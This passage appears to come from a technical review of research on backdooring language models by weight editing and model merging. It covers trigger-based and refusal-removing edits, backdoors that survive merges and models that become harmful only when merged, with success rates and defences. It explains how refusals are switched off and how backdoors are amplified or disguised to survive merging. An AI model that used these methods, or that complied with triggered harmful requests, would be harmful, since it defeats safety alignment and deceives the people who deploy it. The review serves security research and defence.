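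A newer comparison, *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026), finds much less damage from fine-tuning. The researchers used two methods to plant a backdoor that made Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct label any news story containing the trigger as sports. One was poisoned fine-tuning. The other was to give the model's weights to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with a plain-language description of the desired behaviour. Astra could inspect and change the weights but not run the model, and it had no examples of the task.

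Poisoned fine-tuning and Astra both succeeded on all 1,710 test stories with the trigger. Fine-tuning changed 97% to 99.8% of the weights, while Astra changed 0.02% to 0.11%. Accuracy on ordinary stories fell by less than one percentage point with fine-tuning and by 0.3 points or less when Astra edited models already fine-tuned for the task. But Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on news stories, so these results don't show whether the fine-tuned versions got worse at anything else.

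The share of changed weights can also be misleading because it counts every changed weight, however small the change. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Even fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter changed 97% of the weights, because adding the adapter to the model alters whole matrices.

### Backdoors that switch off refusals

BadEdit's tasks have short, fixed outputs. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the method works for more complex text. A backdoor that switches off safety alignment is a hard case, because the model has to give a different, detailed answer to every harmful request without refusing halfway through.

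*Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) introduced JailbreakEdit, which inserts a jailbreak backdoor by editing a model's weights. It uses ROME's formula with the trigger as the key. The value makes the model likely to open its answer with any of several phrases of agreement, instead of one fixed word. A language model continues from what it has already written, so an answer that opens with agreement is more likely to comply. With four phrases, the edit took under 16 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

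A classifier decided whether each answer followed the harmful request. The success rates below cover three sets of prompts, 1,174 in total.

| Model | Untampered | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.1% | 10.9% | 62.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 39.5% | 47.5% | 86.8% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 21.5% | 19.9% | 76.2% |

Vicuna has the highest attack success rate, but the backdoor increases compliance the least on that model. Before the edit, Vicuna already complied with four in ten harmful requests, and the edit raised that rate by 8 percentage points even without the trigger.

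An earlier attack by Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human ratings that developers use in safety training. On Llama 2 it succeeded about 89% of the time with the trigger, more often than JailbreakEdit. Even without the trigger, the poisoned model complied with 17% to 31% of harmful requests, depending on the prompt set, compared with 4% to 14% for the untampered model. Chen, Zhang and Pei found that fewer than 1% of the poisoned model's answers were longer than one sentence, compared with over 99% of JailbreakEdit's. Longer answers have more room for harmful detail, but sentence counts don't measure whether the detail is correct or usable.

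### Models that agree and then refuse

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *DualEdit* that edited models often open with "Sure" but then apologise and refuse, which they call safety fallback. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes the same weakness in earlier editing attacks and attributes it to their focus on the first words of the answer. DualEdit looks for a value that both makes agreement more likely and makes refusal words less likely.

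Jiang and colleagues tested five editing methods on three aligned models. These are the success rates with the trigger, in per cent, averaged here over their three sets of harmful prompts:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 10.9 | 20.3 | 10.9 |
| ROME | 64.2 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| MEMIT | 70.5 | 66.1 | 60.3 |
| BadEdit | 64.7 | 60.1 | 50.6 |
| JailbreakEdit | 59.5 | 62.5 | 58.2 |
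| DualEdit | 79.4 | 78.3 | 71.9 |

BadEdit scored almost perfectly on classification, but not on attacks against safety alignment. MEMIT, a method made for correcting facts, beat both BadEdit and JailbreakEdit on all three models. In Chen, Zhang and Pei's own tests on Llama 2, however, JailbreakEdit beat MEMIT on every prompt set, so small differences between these methods probably depend on how each team set them up. DualEdit's lead is larger, but it was also measured by the team that developed the method.

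Some of the successes are also doubtful. On one prompt set, Jiang and colleagues counted 74% of the answers from Llama 3.1 edited with MEMIT as successes and 51% as fallbacks, so at least a quarter of the answers counted as both. An answer can count as a fallback because it contains a word such as "but", so some of these answers may still have been harmful. In others, the model may have agreed to the request and then provided nothing useful.

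*SafetyEdit* (2026) points out that an attacker must both switch off refusals and make that change depend on the trigger. DualEdit did reasonably well on the second requirement. Without the trigger, its edited models complied with harmful requests less often than the originals on average, although not on every prompt set.

### Whole topics as triggers

*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trigger word with a concept. The key has to represent what many texts about one topic have in common. The user can set off the backdoor without typing anything unusual, so a filter that looks for strange words would miss it. But the attacker loses some control, because ordinary users will also discuss the topic and may discover the behaviour by accident.

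Grimes and colleagues planted such backdoors in several safety-aligned models, using concepts such as computer science and ancient civilizations as triggers. Attackers can also create this kind of trigger by poisoning training data instead of editing weights. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that blend a concept into training texts that carry a chosen label, such as positive sentiment, until the model associates the two.

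### Removing refusals without a trigger

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can leave out the trigger and weaken refusals for every user. Small changes to the weights are enough, and people openly share the resulting models, often with "uncensored" in the name.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Editing-Based Jailbreak against Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, report an average attack success rate of 84.9% on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The edited models scored about the same as the originals on two general benchmarks. The success rate fell to 45.6% on models with strengthened safety training, so the added training offered some resistance even to an attacker who controls the weights.

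*Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks on LLMs* (Maksimov, Aletov et al., 2026) describes an edit that is based on one harmful request but meant to stop the model refusing requests on the whole topic. The method averages the key over texts in which the model writes about related matters, rather than over random short texts, so that the key covers more than one exact wording. Maksimov and colleagues then tested the edited model on requests from the same topic that were not used in the edit.

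| Model | Unseen requests answered harmfully: before → after | Nonsense answers to unseen requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4All-J (6 billion parameters) | 48% → 82% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13% → 64% | 1% or less |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters) | 0% → 39% | 38% |

The table shows the best-performing editing method for each model, as scored by a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. Using associated texts made a clear difference on Llama 3, where the same method with random texts reached 47%. But GPT4All-J had little safety alignment to remove, and the edit damaged Qwen3 badly. The main scores exclude nonsense answers. If the classifier's figures do too, only about 24% of all Qwen3's answers to unseen requests were harmful. The edited Qwen3 also gave incoherent or irrelevant answers to nearly a quarter of harmless prompts.

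Llama 3's answers were also often incomplete. A second judge graded them from 1 (a refusal) to 4 (detailed harmful instructions), and answers to unseen requests on the same topic averaged 2.3. The edit therefore affects more than the original request, but it falls well short of making the model fully answer every request on the topic.

### How narrowly models store refusal

Editing Llama 3 using MEMIT with associated texts made harmful answers about five times as common, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of only 0.05 percentage points across ten evaluations. This suggests that refusal isn't spread evenly through everything the model knows, because removing it would then have damaged everything else.

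But refusal isn't completely separate from other abilities. Maksimov and colleagues also tested methods that suppress a single direction in the model's internal states, a pattern that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. On Llama 3, these methods weakened refusals about as much as editing did but lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 4 points. Doubling the strength of the basic version raised the share of nonsense answers to unseen requests from zero to 32% but barely increased harmfulness.

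The experiments show that refusing depends on parts of the model that someone can change without destroying the rest, but they can't show that a model stores refusal in one place. Recognising a harmful request may involve many other parts, which the edit leaves intact. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that internal activity varied less across harmful requests than across harmless ones, but they suggest this is because their harmless questions covered a wider range of subjects.

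### What editing adds

All of these attacks require the model's weights, so they don't work against a model offered only through an online service. The attacker must also distribute the altered copy and persuade people to use it instead of the original. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that people can upload and download altered models without any verification, which makes distribution easy. The success rates above don't measure how often attackers could persuade people to use the altered copy.

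Most of the models tested have between 6 and 13 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B is the main exception, and editing worked less well on it than on the others. It is also newer and better aligned, so its size may not be the reason.

Fine-tuning GPT-J took four and a half hours, so the greater speed of editing would matter little to an attacker who is prepared to build a false identity and promote a model. It is more useful to someone who wants to tamper with dozens of models or test many versions of one attack. Editing also needs no poisoned dataset that a defender could inspect, but an attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint has no reason to publish the training data anyway.

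Precision is a more convincing advantage of weight editing. In two of these comparisons, poisoned training damaged unrelated abilities or made the model misbehave without the trigger. A tester who has the original model could notice either change. These side effects aren't inevitable, at least for a small model with a simple task. After poisoned fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' models mislabelled at most 1.3% of ordinary stories from other categories as sports.

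Editing may also come to require less expertise. An attacker using BadEdit needs to understand the model's internal structure, whereas Wang and colleagues gave Astra a written request. But of the five LLMs they tried as editors, only Astra succeeded on all three target models, two of which were small image classifiers. They did not try to remove refusals this way.

An attacker who only wants harmful text doesn't need a hidden trigger, because they can run an uncensored model on their own computer. A backdoor that switches off refusals is useful mainly when another organisation runs the model and the attacker can get text into its input, for example to make a company's chatbot produce something harmful. BadEdit's simpler backdoors have a more obvious criminal use, because a trigger that makes the model output a particular label could get a fraudulent message past an automatic filter.

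## Harmful behaviour that survives merging

If an attacker contributes a backdoored model to somebody else's merge, the backdoor may stop working because merging mixes the attacker's changes with other people's. An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't have this problem. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested existing backdoors that succeeded on nearly 100% of inputs in single image classifiers. After merging, all of them succeeded on less than 20%.

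### Why an ordinary backdoor fades

Merging multiplies each task vector by a merging coefficient, which is usually well below 1. Suppose a backdoor works only when its strength is above 1, and fine-tuning gives it a strength of 2. It works in the attacker's own model, which contains the whole task vector. Merging that model with a coefficient of 0.3 reduces the strength to 0.6, so the backdoor stops working. A backdoor with an initial strength of 4 would drop to 1.2 and still work after the merge.

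The backdoor's strength therefore has to exceed 1 divided by the coefficient. For a coefficient of 0.3, a common choice for Task Arithmetic, the threshold is about 3.3. Simple averaging of six models gives each a coefficient of one sixth, so the strength has to exceed 6. Ordinary training is unlikely to reach that strength, because little is left to correct once the backdoor works in the attacker's own model.

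Real models respond nonlinearly, but there is some evidence of a threshold. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) amplified a backdoor step by step before merging it into a language model. On one of three tasks, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0% to 56% and then to nearly 100%. On the other two tasks it was 100% even without amplification, so the threshold seems to depend on the task.

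### Why unrelated models barely interfere

The other models in a merge could also cancel the backdoor if they change the weights in the opposite direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two task vectors match, from 1 (the same) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Zhang, Chi and colleagues found an average of 0.042 between task vectors for different image tasks. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) compared attack vectors for language models with ordinary task vectors and found −0.01 for a backdoor and 0.006 for an attack on refusals.

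Suppose a backdoor has a strength of 4, and another model's task vector has a length of 10 on the same scale and a cosine similarity of −0.01 with the backdoor. The other model pushes against the backdoor by 0.1, which a coefficient of 0.3 reduces to 0.03. The coefficient alone cuts the backdoor's strength from 4 to 1.2. The other model lowers it only a little further, to 1.17, and the backdoor still works.

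This applies only to unrelated tasks. Models fine-tuned for the same task have similar task vectors, and *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) focuses on merges of such models because a resilient backdoor is harder to create there. Merging in a model with extra safety training may also directly counteract an attack on refusals. Even perpendicular changes can affect each other's results, because each layer works on the previous layer's output.

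### BadMerging and LoBAM: image classifiers

BadMerging was the first backdoor attack designed for merging. The attacker knows the base model, has data for one task and contributes one model, but doesn't know the other tasks, the merging method or the coefficients. The attack can target the attacker's own task or another contributor's. For example, an attacker could contribute a classifier of everyday objects that makes the merged model mistake a speed-limit sign for a stop sign whenever the trigger appears in the image. Targeting another contributor's task also requires a few images of the target class.

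The central idea is to make the trigger work at both ends of the range of coefficients. At a coefficient of 0, the merged model contains nothing from the attacker, so Zhang, Chi and colleagues look for a trigger that already pushes the untouched base model towards the target class. Fine-tuning then makes the same trigger work at a coefficient of 1. On the number line, the trigger adds a fixed amount that merging can't shrink. If that amount is 0.5, even a backdoor of strength 2 reaches 1.1 at a coefficient of 0.3.

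An attack that works at both ends of the coefficient's range can still fail in between. As the coefficient changes, the model's internal representation of the image moves from one point to another, and the region that counts as "stop sign" may be curved, so the path can leave it. BadMerging therefore also trains on points along the path.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues cover six merging methods, including simple averaging, Task Arithmetic and TIES, and report success rates above 90% for both kinds of attack. In *LoBAM*, a separate team (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar rates of 98.6% when the target was the attacker's own task and 98.3% when it was another contributor's.

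But these results depend on full fine-tuning. When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker's model with low-rank adapters, BadMerging's success rate fell to between 47% and 59% on the attacker's own task and between 30% and 42% on another task. This is probably because adapters change the weights much less. When the target was the attacker's own task, the distance from the base model fell from 129 to between 4 and 8, so there was less of the backdoor in the weights before merging.

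LoBAM makes up for this by amplifying the backdoor. The attacker trains one poisoned model and one clean model, subtracts the clean weights from the poisoned ones to isolate the backdoor, scales up the difference and adds it back to the clean model. This strengthens the backdoor without strengthening everything else the model learned. The attacker knows as little about the merge as in BadMerging.

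Yin and colleagues merged one malicious model with five ordinary ones and tested four merging methods. The fourth, AdaMerging, learns its coefficients from unlabelled data. The ranges below cover three combinations of tasks and both kinds of target, with adapters for every attack.

| Attack | Simple averaging, Task Arithmetic and TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary backdoors | under 4% | under 3% |
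| BadMerging | 32–66% | 10–36% |
| LoBAM | 95–100% | 71–90% |

They also tried multiplying the whole malicious model instead of the difference. The success rate fell below 1%, which they take as evidence that amplification has to be selective. The test gives limited support for this, because multiplying the whole model also multiplies the base model's weights, which would damage almost any model. An attacker could instead amplify only the task vector, and this test doesn't show how well that would work.

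Researchers still use both attacks to test defences for classifiers. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), for example, uses BadMerging to represent attackers who have the resources for full fine-tuning and LoBAM for those who don't.

### Merge Hijacking: language models

Yuan and colleagues studied the same problem in LLMs. Their attacker knows the base model and has some public datasets, but doesn't know how many other models the merge will include, what they do or how the user will combine them. The attacker wants the merged model to answer with one fixed word whenever the trigger appears, whatever the task.

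Merge Hijacking isolates a backdoor in much the same way as LoBAM, by comparing a poisoned model with a clean one. It differs in three ways:

- It trains both models on a mixture of tasks, so that the backdoor is less tied to any one of them.
- It removes some of the changes at random, mostly small ones, to reduce interference with other tasks.
- After adding the amplified backdoor to the base model, it fine-tunes the result on the task that the attacker advertises. A user who checks the model before merging then finds that it does its job.

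Yuan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen-7B. They merged three models at a time using Task Arithmetic, DARE, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs. DELLA is a version of DARE that is more likely to delete small changes, and Model Breadcrumbs deletes the smallest and largest changes. The backdoor succeeded on 100% of inputs with Task Arithmetic and on 89% to 97% with the other three methods. On Llama 3 with Task Arithmetic, accuracy on clean inputs fell by 3.4 percentage points on the attacker's task and by at most 1 point on the others.

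These tasks were simple, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether a tweet contains hate speech. In tests on harder tasks, the backdoor worked on 97% of maths problems and 93% of programming problems after a merge with a code-writing model. When the researchers merged their model with two of other people's published maths models, the success rate was between 77% and 81%. The success rate also fell as the target output got longer.

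### RogueMerge: attacks on generated text

RogueMerge, published in June 2026, covers four kinds of harm. One is a backdoor that makes the model produce a fixed web address. The other three make the merged model more vulnerable to prompts that attackers already use:

- **Prompt injection** places an instruction in the input that overrides the original one.
- **Jailbreaking** uses specially written prompts to get around refusals.
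- **System prompt extraction** makes the model reveal the hidden instructions of the company or person who deployed it.

The attacker knows as little about the merge as in the earlier attacks, but has data for the task they advertise and a small set of examples of the behaviour they want.

Instead of planting the behaviour first and amplifying it afterwards, RogueMerge simulates a merge during training. It looks for a task vector that works even with the worst interference that an unknown merge might add:

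min over τ of E_λ [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of L(θ(base) + λτ + ε) ]

- τ is the attacker's task vector, and λ is a merging coefficient drawn at random from a common range. E_λ means the average over these draws.
- ε stands for the combined interference from the other models, and δ limits its size.
- L is the loss on the attack examples. It is low when the simulated merged model does what the attacker wants.

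For each coefficient, the inner part of the formula finds the interference that would damage the attack most. The outer part then changes τ so that the attack works despite that interference. On the number line, if the coefficient is 0.3 and the worst interference takes away 0.2, the backdoor needs a strength above 4, because 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 = 1. Ordinary training can stop as soon as the backdoor works in the attacker's model, but this training continues until the backdoor is strong enough for the merge.

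The full method also penalises any loss of usefulness and trains on the worst small variations of the attack prompts. In merges made with Task Arithmetic, ordinary fine-tuning gave a jailbreaking success rate of 4%. Simulating the merge raised it to 42%, and adding the prompt variations raised it to 76%.

Training against worst-case interference helps a lot, even though the measured cosine similarities are close to zero. System prompt extraction succeeded 78% of the time with this training, compared with less than 30% when the interference was random. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that the worst case pushes the attack into a flat part of the loss, where changes of any kind do little harm to it. If so, the training protects the attack against more than the opposing push that cosine similarity measures.

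Their main tests used Llama 3 8B. They merged the attacker's model with three others, for maths, medicine and multilingual questions, and added a safety-trained model in the jailbreaking tests. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over Task Arithmetic, TIES, DELLA and AIM, which adjusts each weight according to how the model uses it. The first number is for new prompts of the kind used in training (in-domain), and the second is for prompts from other sources or tasks (out-of-domain).

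| Harm | Clean merge | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoBAM | Merge Hijacking | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22.5 / 51.9 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Jailbreaking | 2 / 27 | 3 / 39.9 | 18.5 / 53.5 | 3.8 / 40.8 | 77.3 / 68.3 |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8 / 8 | 11 / 14.4 | 39.8 / 39.4 | 16.3 / 20.6 | 78 / 78.9 |
| Prompt injection | 29.5 / 34.6 | 42.8 / 39 | 42.3 / 44.4 | 43.3 / 42 | 48.3 / 47.3 |

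The backdoor result is the clearest because no clean merge produced the web address. In the jailbreaking tests, RogueMerge raises compliance by 75 percentage points on simple harmful requests like those in its training data. On prompts from other sources, including tricks collected from real users, the increase is 41 points because the clean merge already complies with 27% of them.

RogueMerge is much less effective for prompt injection. It reaches only 48.3% in-domain, compared with 29.5% for the clean merge and 42.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang, He and colleagues explain that the model has to solve the injected task correctly to score, so a weak model limits the result. They point to the more capable Qwen2.5-7B, where the rates were 57% in-domain and 56.5% out-of-domain. But the clean merge also scored higher there on out-of-domain prompts. With Task Arithmetic, RogueMerge added 20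 points in-domain and 13 out-of-domain on Llama 3, and 23 and 13 on Qwen, so the better model raised the scores more than it raised the effect of the attack.

The attack worked in more than one set-up. The backdoor still worked 84.3% of the time when the other models came from a further-trained version of the base model. In merges of up to five tasks, the jailbreaking rate fell from 88% to 63.8%, so other models weaken the attack.

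The narrow range of coefficients tested is a more serious limitation. Zhang, He and colleagues varied the attacker's coefficient between 0.25 and 0.4 and say that people rarely use values as low as 0.1. But *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* used 0.1 for TIES. A coefficient of 0.1 would require a strength above 10 on the number line, so RogueMerge's results may not hold for merges that give each model so little weight.

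### Why the results disagree

In the RogueMerge tests, Merge Hijacking's backdoor scored 0% with every merging method, although the original paper had reported between 89% and 100%. LoBAM's backdoor scored 22.5% in-domain, compared with 95% or more in most of its original tests on images.

Zhang, He and colleagues blame the change from classification to free text. A classifier chooses from a short list, so a small shift inside the model often doesn't change its answer. An LLM writes one token at a time, and every token of the target has to be right. If a model gets each token of a five-token target right 99% of the time, it produces the whole target 95% of the time. If merging lowers its accuracy on each token to 80%, it produces the whole target only 33% of the time.

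This is a plausible reason for LoBAM's decline, since its designers tested it only on images. It explains much less about Merge Hijacking, which Zhang, He and colleagues describe as an attack designed for classification. Most of Yuan and colleagues' tasks did have short answers, but the models were LLMs that had to write out the target word, and the attack also worked on maths and code. Other differences between the two tests may matter as much:

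| | Original test of Merge Hijacking | Re-test by the RogueMerge team |
|---|---|---|
| Target output | One word | A web address |
| Models in the merge | 3 | 4 |
| Usual coefficient | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Training examples per model | 500 | 20,000 |
| Datasets used to isolate the backdoor | 4 | 1 |
| Backdoor success, Task Arithmetic | 100% | 0% |

The longer target may be part of the explanation, since Yuan and colleagues also found that success falls with length. The number of datasets can't explain a fall to zero by itself, because they still reached 87% success with only one. The amount of training is a more likely explanation. The weights of models trained on 20,000 examples probably differ more from the base model's than those of models trained on 500, so they may interfere more. The attacker's final round of fine-tuning was also longer in the re-test, which could have made the backdoor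 less likely to survive merging. But Yuan and colleagues' backdoor survived merges with published maths models at least 77% of the time, so merging with well-trained models doesn't always remove it.

Re-tests of LoBAM have also given conflicting results. When Yuan and colleagues adapted it to LLMs with a modest amplification, the backdoor succeeded on less than 1% of inputs with Llama 3 but on 72% to 88% with Qwen and Mistral. A stronger amplification raised the success rate to 100% on all three. It also ruined the attacker's model, which scored 0% on its advertised task with Llama 3, so nobody who checked it would have chosen it for a merge. A success rate for LoBAM is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the amplification used and how much usefulness the model lost.

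LoBAM's higher score on out-of-domain prompts may also result from how it was tested. Zhang, He and colleagues isolated its backdoor using a separate dataset, and they give maths as an example of one. They also count maths prompts as out-of-domain, because the attacker's advertised task is following instructions. The out-of-domain prompts may therefore have been closer than the in-domain ones to the data used to isolate LoBAM's backdoor.

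All of these comparisons come from teams presenting a rival method. RogueMerge shares three authors with BadMerging but leaves that earlier attack out of its comparison because the attack's mechanism doesn't suit generated text. RogueMerge reports that it kept the original settings for LoBAM and Merge Hijacking and that further tuning made little difference. It also reports that both backdoors worked 100% of the time before merging, so their failure afterwards isn't simply because they were planted badly. But it doesn't report testing its version of Merge Hijacking in the original set-up, which would show whether that version matches the original.

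Yuan and colleagues' re-test of BadMerging is weaker. The attack's success rate was 0% both before and after merging, so the result can't be used to tell whether merging removes the backdoor. They also left out the search for a trigger, which is half of the method. Yin and colleagues' re-test is the most convincing of the three because they first reproduced BadMerging's high success rate and then changed only the type of fine-tuning.

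The 0% and 100% results for Merge Hijacking are best read as specific to their set-ups. RogueMerge has broader evidence, covering four kinds of harm and more heavily trained models, but its figures also come from its designers.

### How the attacks fared against defences

Zhang, He and colleagues tested several ways to weaken RogueMerge in models merged with Task Arithmetic. The table shows success rates over all prompts, in per cent. The last row is this report's average of their results for clean merges.

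| Defence | Backdoor | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 69.8 | 78 | 49 |
| Strictest limit on the size of each task vector | 0 | 29.5 | 66 | 36.7 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.3 | 58.3 | 77.3 | 49 |
| Distillation (training on another model's answers) | 59.8 | 65.5 | 74 | 45 |
| Pruning weights linked to the attack | not tested | 63 | 37.3 | 45 |
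| Clean merge, no attack | 0 | 14.5 | 7 | 33.7 |

The study concludes that limiting the size of task vectors reduces usefulness too much. That is true compared with the attacked merge, which scored higher on ordinary tasks than the clean merge, but the loss is sometimes small compared with the clean merge. A middle setting cut the backdoor's success rate to 40.5% and left the merged model as useful as a clean merge, at 123% of the base model's score. The strictest limit removed most of the extra prompt injection and lowered usefulness by 2 points. For the backdoor and system prompt extraction, the same limit lowered usefulness further, to 112%. A clean merge with the same limit would be a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

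Pruning halved the success rate of system prompt extraction with almost no loss of usefulness, a larger effect than the slight reduction they describe. However, defenders would need examples of the attack to prune this way.

Rewording the user's input cut Merge Hijacking's success rate from 100% to about 40%. A filter that compares the merged model's output with that of another model removed the fixed word completely, but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 9 to 28 points. Fine-tuning and pruning the merged model had no effect on the backdoor.

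Detection was less successful than repair. Comparing weights didn't distinguish RogueMerge's malicious models from ordinary ones, and two tools that search for backdoors missed its backdoor. Known attack prompts do reveal the other three harms in their standard form, because the model is always vulnerable to them. But when Zhang, He and colleagues made those vulnerabilities depend on a trigger, tests without the trigger gave nearly the same results as for a clean model, and attacks with the trigger remained about as successful.

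## Models that become harmful only when merged

A careful tester may catch a merge-surviving attack before the merge, but can't catch a merge-activated attack then because the harmful behavior appears only after somebody combines the models. Such attacks are possible because two harmless changes to a model can be harmful together.

### Why safe parts can have an unsafe sum

Harmful behaviour appears when its strength exceeds 1 on the number line used above for backdoors. Suppose two fine-tuned models each have a strength of 0.7, so both are safe. Task Arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 adds both task vectors in full, which gives the merged model a strength of 1.4. Averaging the same models gives each a coefficient of 0.5, so the strength stays at 0.7. The person merging the models chooses the coefficient, and any value above about 0.71 makes the merged model harmful.

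An attack that relied only on adding up small changes from several models would fail if the models were averaged, because the average of changes that are each too small to cause harm is also too small. To work under averaging, the attack also needs something else, such as changes that hide the harm in each model and cancel out when the models are merged.

Suppose models A and B both have a harmful strength of 1.5, but A has a disguise of +1 and B has a disguise of −1. The harm shows only if the strength minus the size of the disguise, ignoring its sign, exceeds 1.

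| | Strength | Disguise | Strength minus size of disguise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.5 | +1 | 0.5 | safe |
| B alone | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | safe |
| Average (0.5 and 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | harmful |
| Coefficients 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | +0.2 | 1.3 | harmful |
| Coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.5 | +0.8 | 0.7 | safe |
| Coefficients 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | safe |

A user could defeat this attack without knowing about it, because low merging coefficients weaken the harmful behavior and unequal ones leave it partly hidden. An attacker who can't choose the coefficients has to make the attack work over as wide a range as possible.

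### MergeBackdoor: training the models together

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, introduced MergeBackdoor, in which the attacker supplies several models and trains them jointly. The models are harmful only when merged. In their conference slides, they contrast this with earlier attacks, in which one of the models is already harmful before merging.

Each separate model has to give the correct answer even when the trigger is present, while the merged model has to give the attacker's answer. The attacker trains the separate models to answer correctly on inputs with and without the trigger. The attacker also trains a merge of the current models on the same kinds of input, but with the attacker's answer wherever the trigger appears. Both sets of corrections are applied to the separate models, and the merge is then updated. The attacker doesn't have to design a way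 to hide the behaviour, because the training searches for any combination of weights that meets both requirements.

Wang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, the text classifier BERT and two LLMs (Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B), using six image datasets and six text datasets. The attack succeeded about as often as random guessing on the separate models, but its success rate reached nearly 100% on the merged models. The rate for random guessing depends on the dataset. A model that ignores the trigger still gives the attacker's label about 10% of the time if there are ten equally common labels, and about half the time if there are two, as in a set of film reviews.

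The merges used simple averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE. In further tests on the two classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor stayed strong under different settings as long as the merged model still did its ordinary tasks well. A user who lowered the merging coefficients enough to remove the backdoor would therefore probably lose the abilities they wanted from the merge. The backdoor also kept working when other models were merged with the attacker's.

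The LLMs in these tests, like the classifiers, only had to choose labels, so the results don't show that two safe models can combine into one that writes harmful instructions.

### TrojanMerge: splitting an attack on refusals

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrojanMerge, which attacks refusals directly and uses no trigger. The method starts with a change, ΔW, to the first matrix in a model's feed-forward blocks. Subtracting ΔW from that matrix makes the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers compute ΔW with a technique from the editing attack described earlier that removed refusals without a trigger, which three of them developed.

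TrojanMerge then splits the attack between two models. If U₁ and U₂ are the original matrices, the attacker publishes U₁ − ΔU₁ and U₂ − ΔU₂, where

ΔU₁ + ΔU₂ = 2ΔW

A user who averages the two models gets the average of the original matrices minus ΔW, which is the unsafe version. Any ΔU₁ and ΔU₂ that average to ΔW can be written as ΔU₁ = ΔW + Z and ΔU₂ = ΔW − Z. Each model therefore contains the whole attack, ΔW, plus or minus a term Z that disguises it and cancels when the user averages the models.

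The search for a suitable pair has two further aims:

- **Safety of the separate models.** For a harmful request x, the change ΔUᵢx should point along the same line as the layer's normal response Uᵢx. The attack then alters the size of that response but hardly its direction.
- **Usefulness.** ΔUᵢ should be perpendicular to the matrix that remains after the change. This means that multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the products gives zero.

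The first aim conflicts with making the merged model harmful. Two versions of the same base model respond to a request in much the same way, so if neither change altered the direction of that response, their average would hardly alter it either. The search can therefore only find a compromise, which may explain why some of the altered models became less safe on their own.

The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. Li and colleagues don't explain how they judged the answers.

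| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model 1 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Original model 2 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Originals merged | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Altered model 1 | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Altered model 2 | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Altered models merged | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

Merging clearly makes the altered models much more harmful, and merging the originals doesn't have this effect. But Li and colleagues say that the altered models are about as safe as the originals before any merging, which is true of only three of the six. Harmfulness rose by more than 20 percentage points in both Llama 2 models and one of the Llama 3 models, so anyone who ran the same requests on the originals would notice the difference.

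The altered models' scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, also fell by 5 to 10 points for the Llama models and by 14 to 16 for Mistral, which is more than the study's description of "minimal" degradation suggests. Users who choose models by their benchmark scores might never pick the altered ones.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on three pairs of models, one from each of three families. The study's count of nine models also includes the three base models from which these pairs derive. Averaged over the families, the harmful rate was 74% to 79% with each of four merging methods. These figures are close to a best case for the attacker, because the researchers searched for the most harmful merging settings wherever they had not fixed them in advance.

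The effect of those settings is mostly consistent with the disguise cancelling out in the merge. With weights x and 1 − x, the merge contains ΔW + (2x − 1)Z, so less of the disguise cancels as the weights become more unequal. Mistral's harmful rate was 84.8% at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but 46.9% at 0.9 and 0.1. Li and colleagues also tried a merging method that chooses the weights using safety data. It put almost all the weight on one model, which they count as a failure of the defence. The user would not get a real merge, but the resulting model would be much safer than the merged one.

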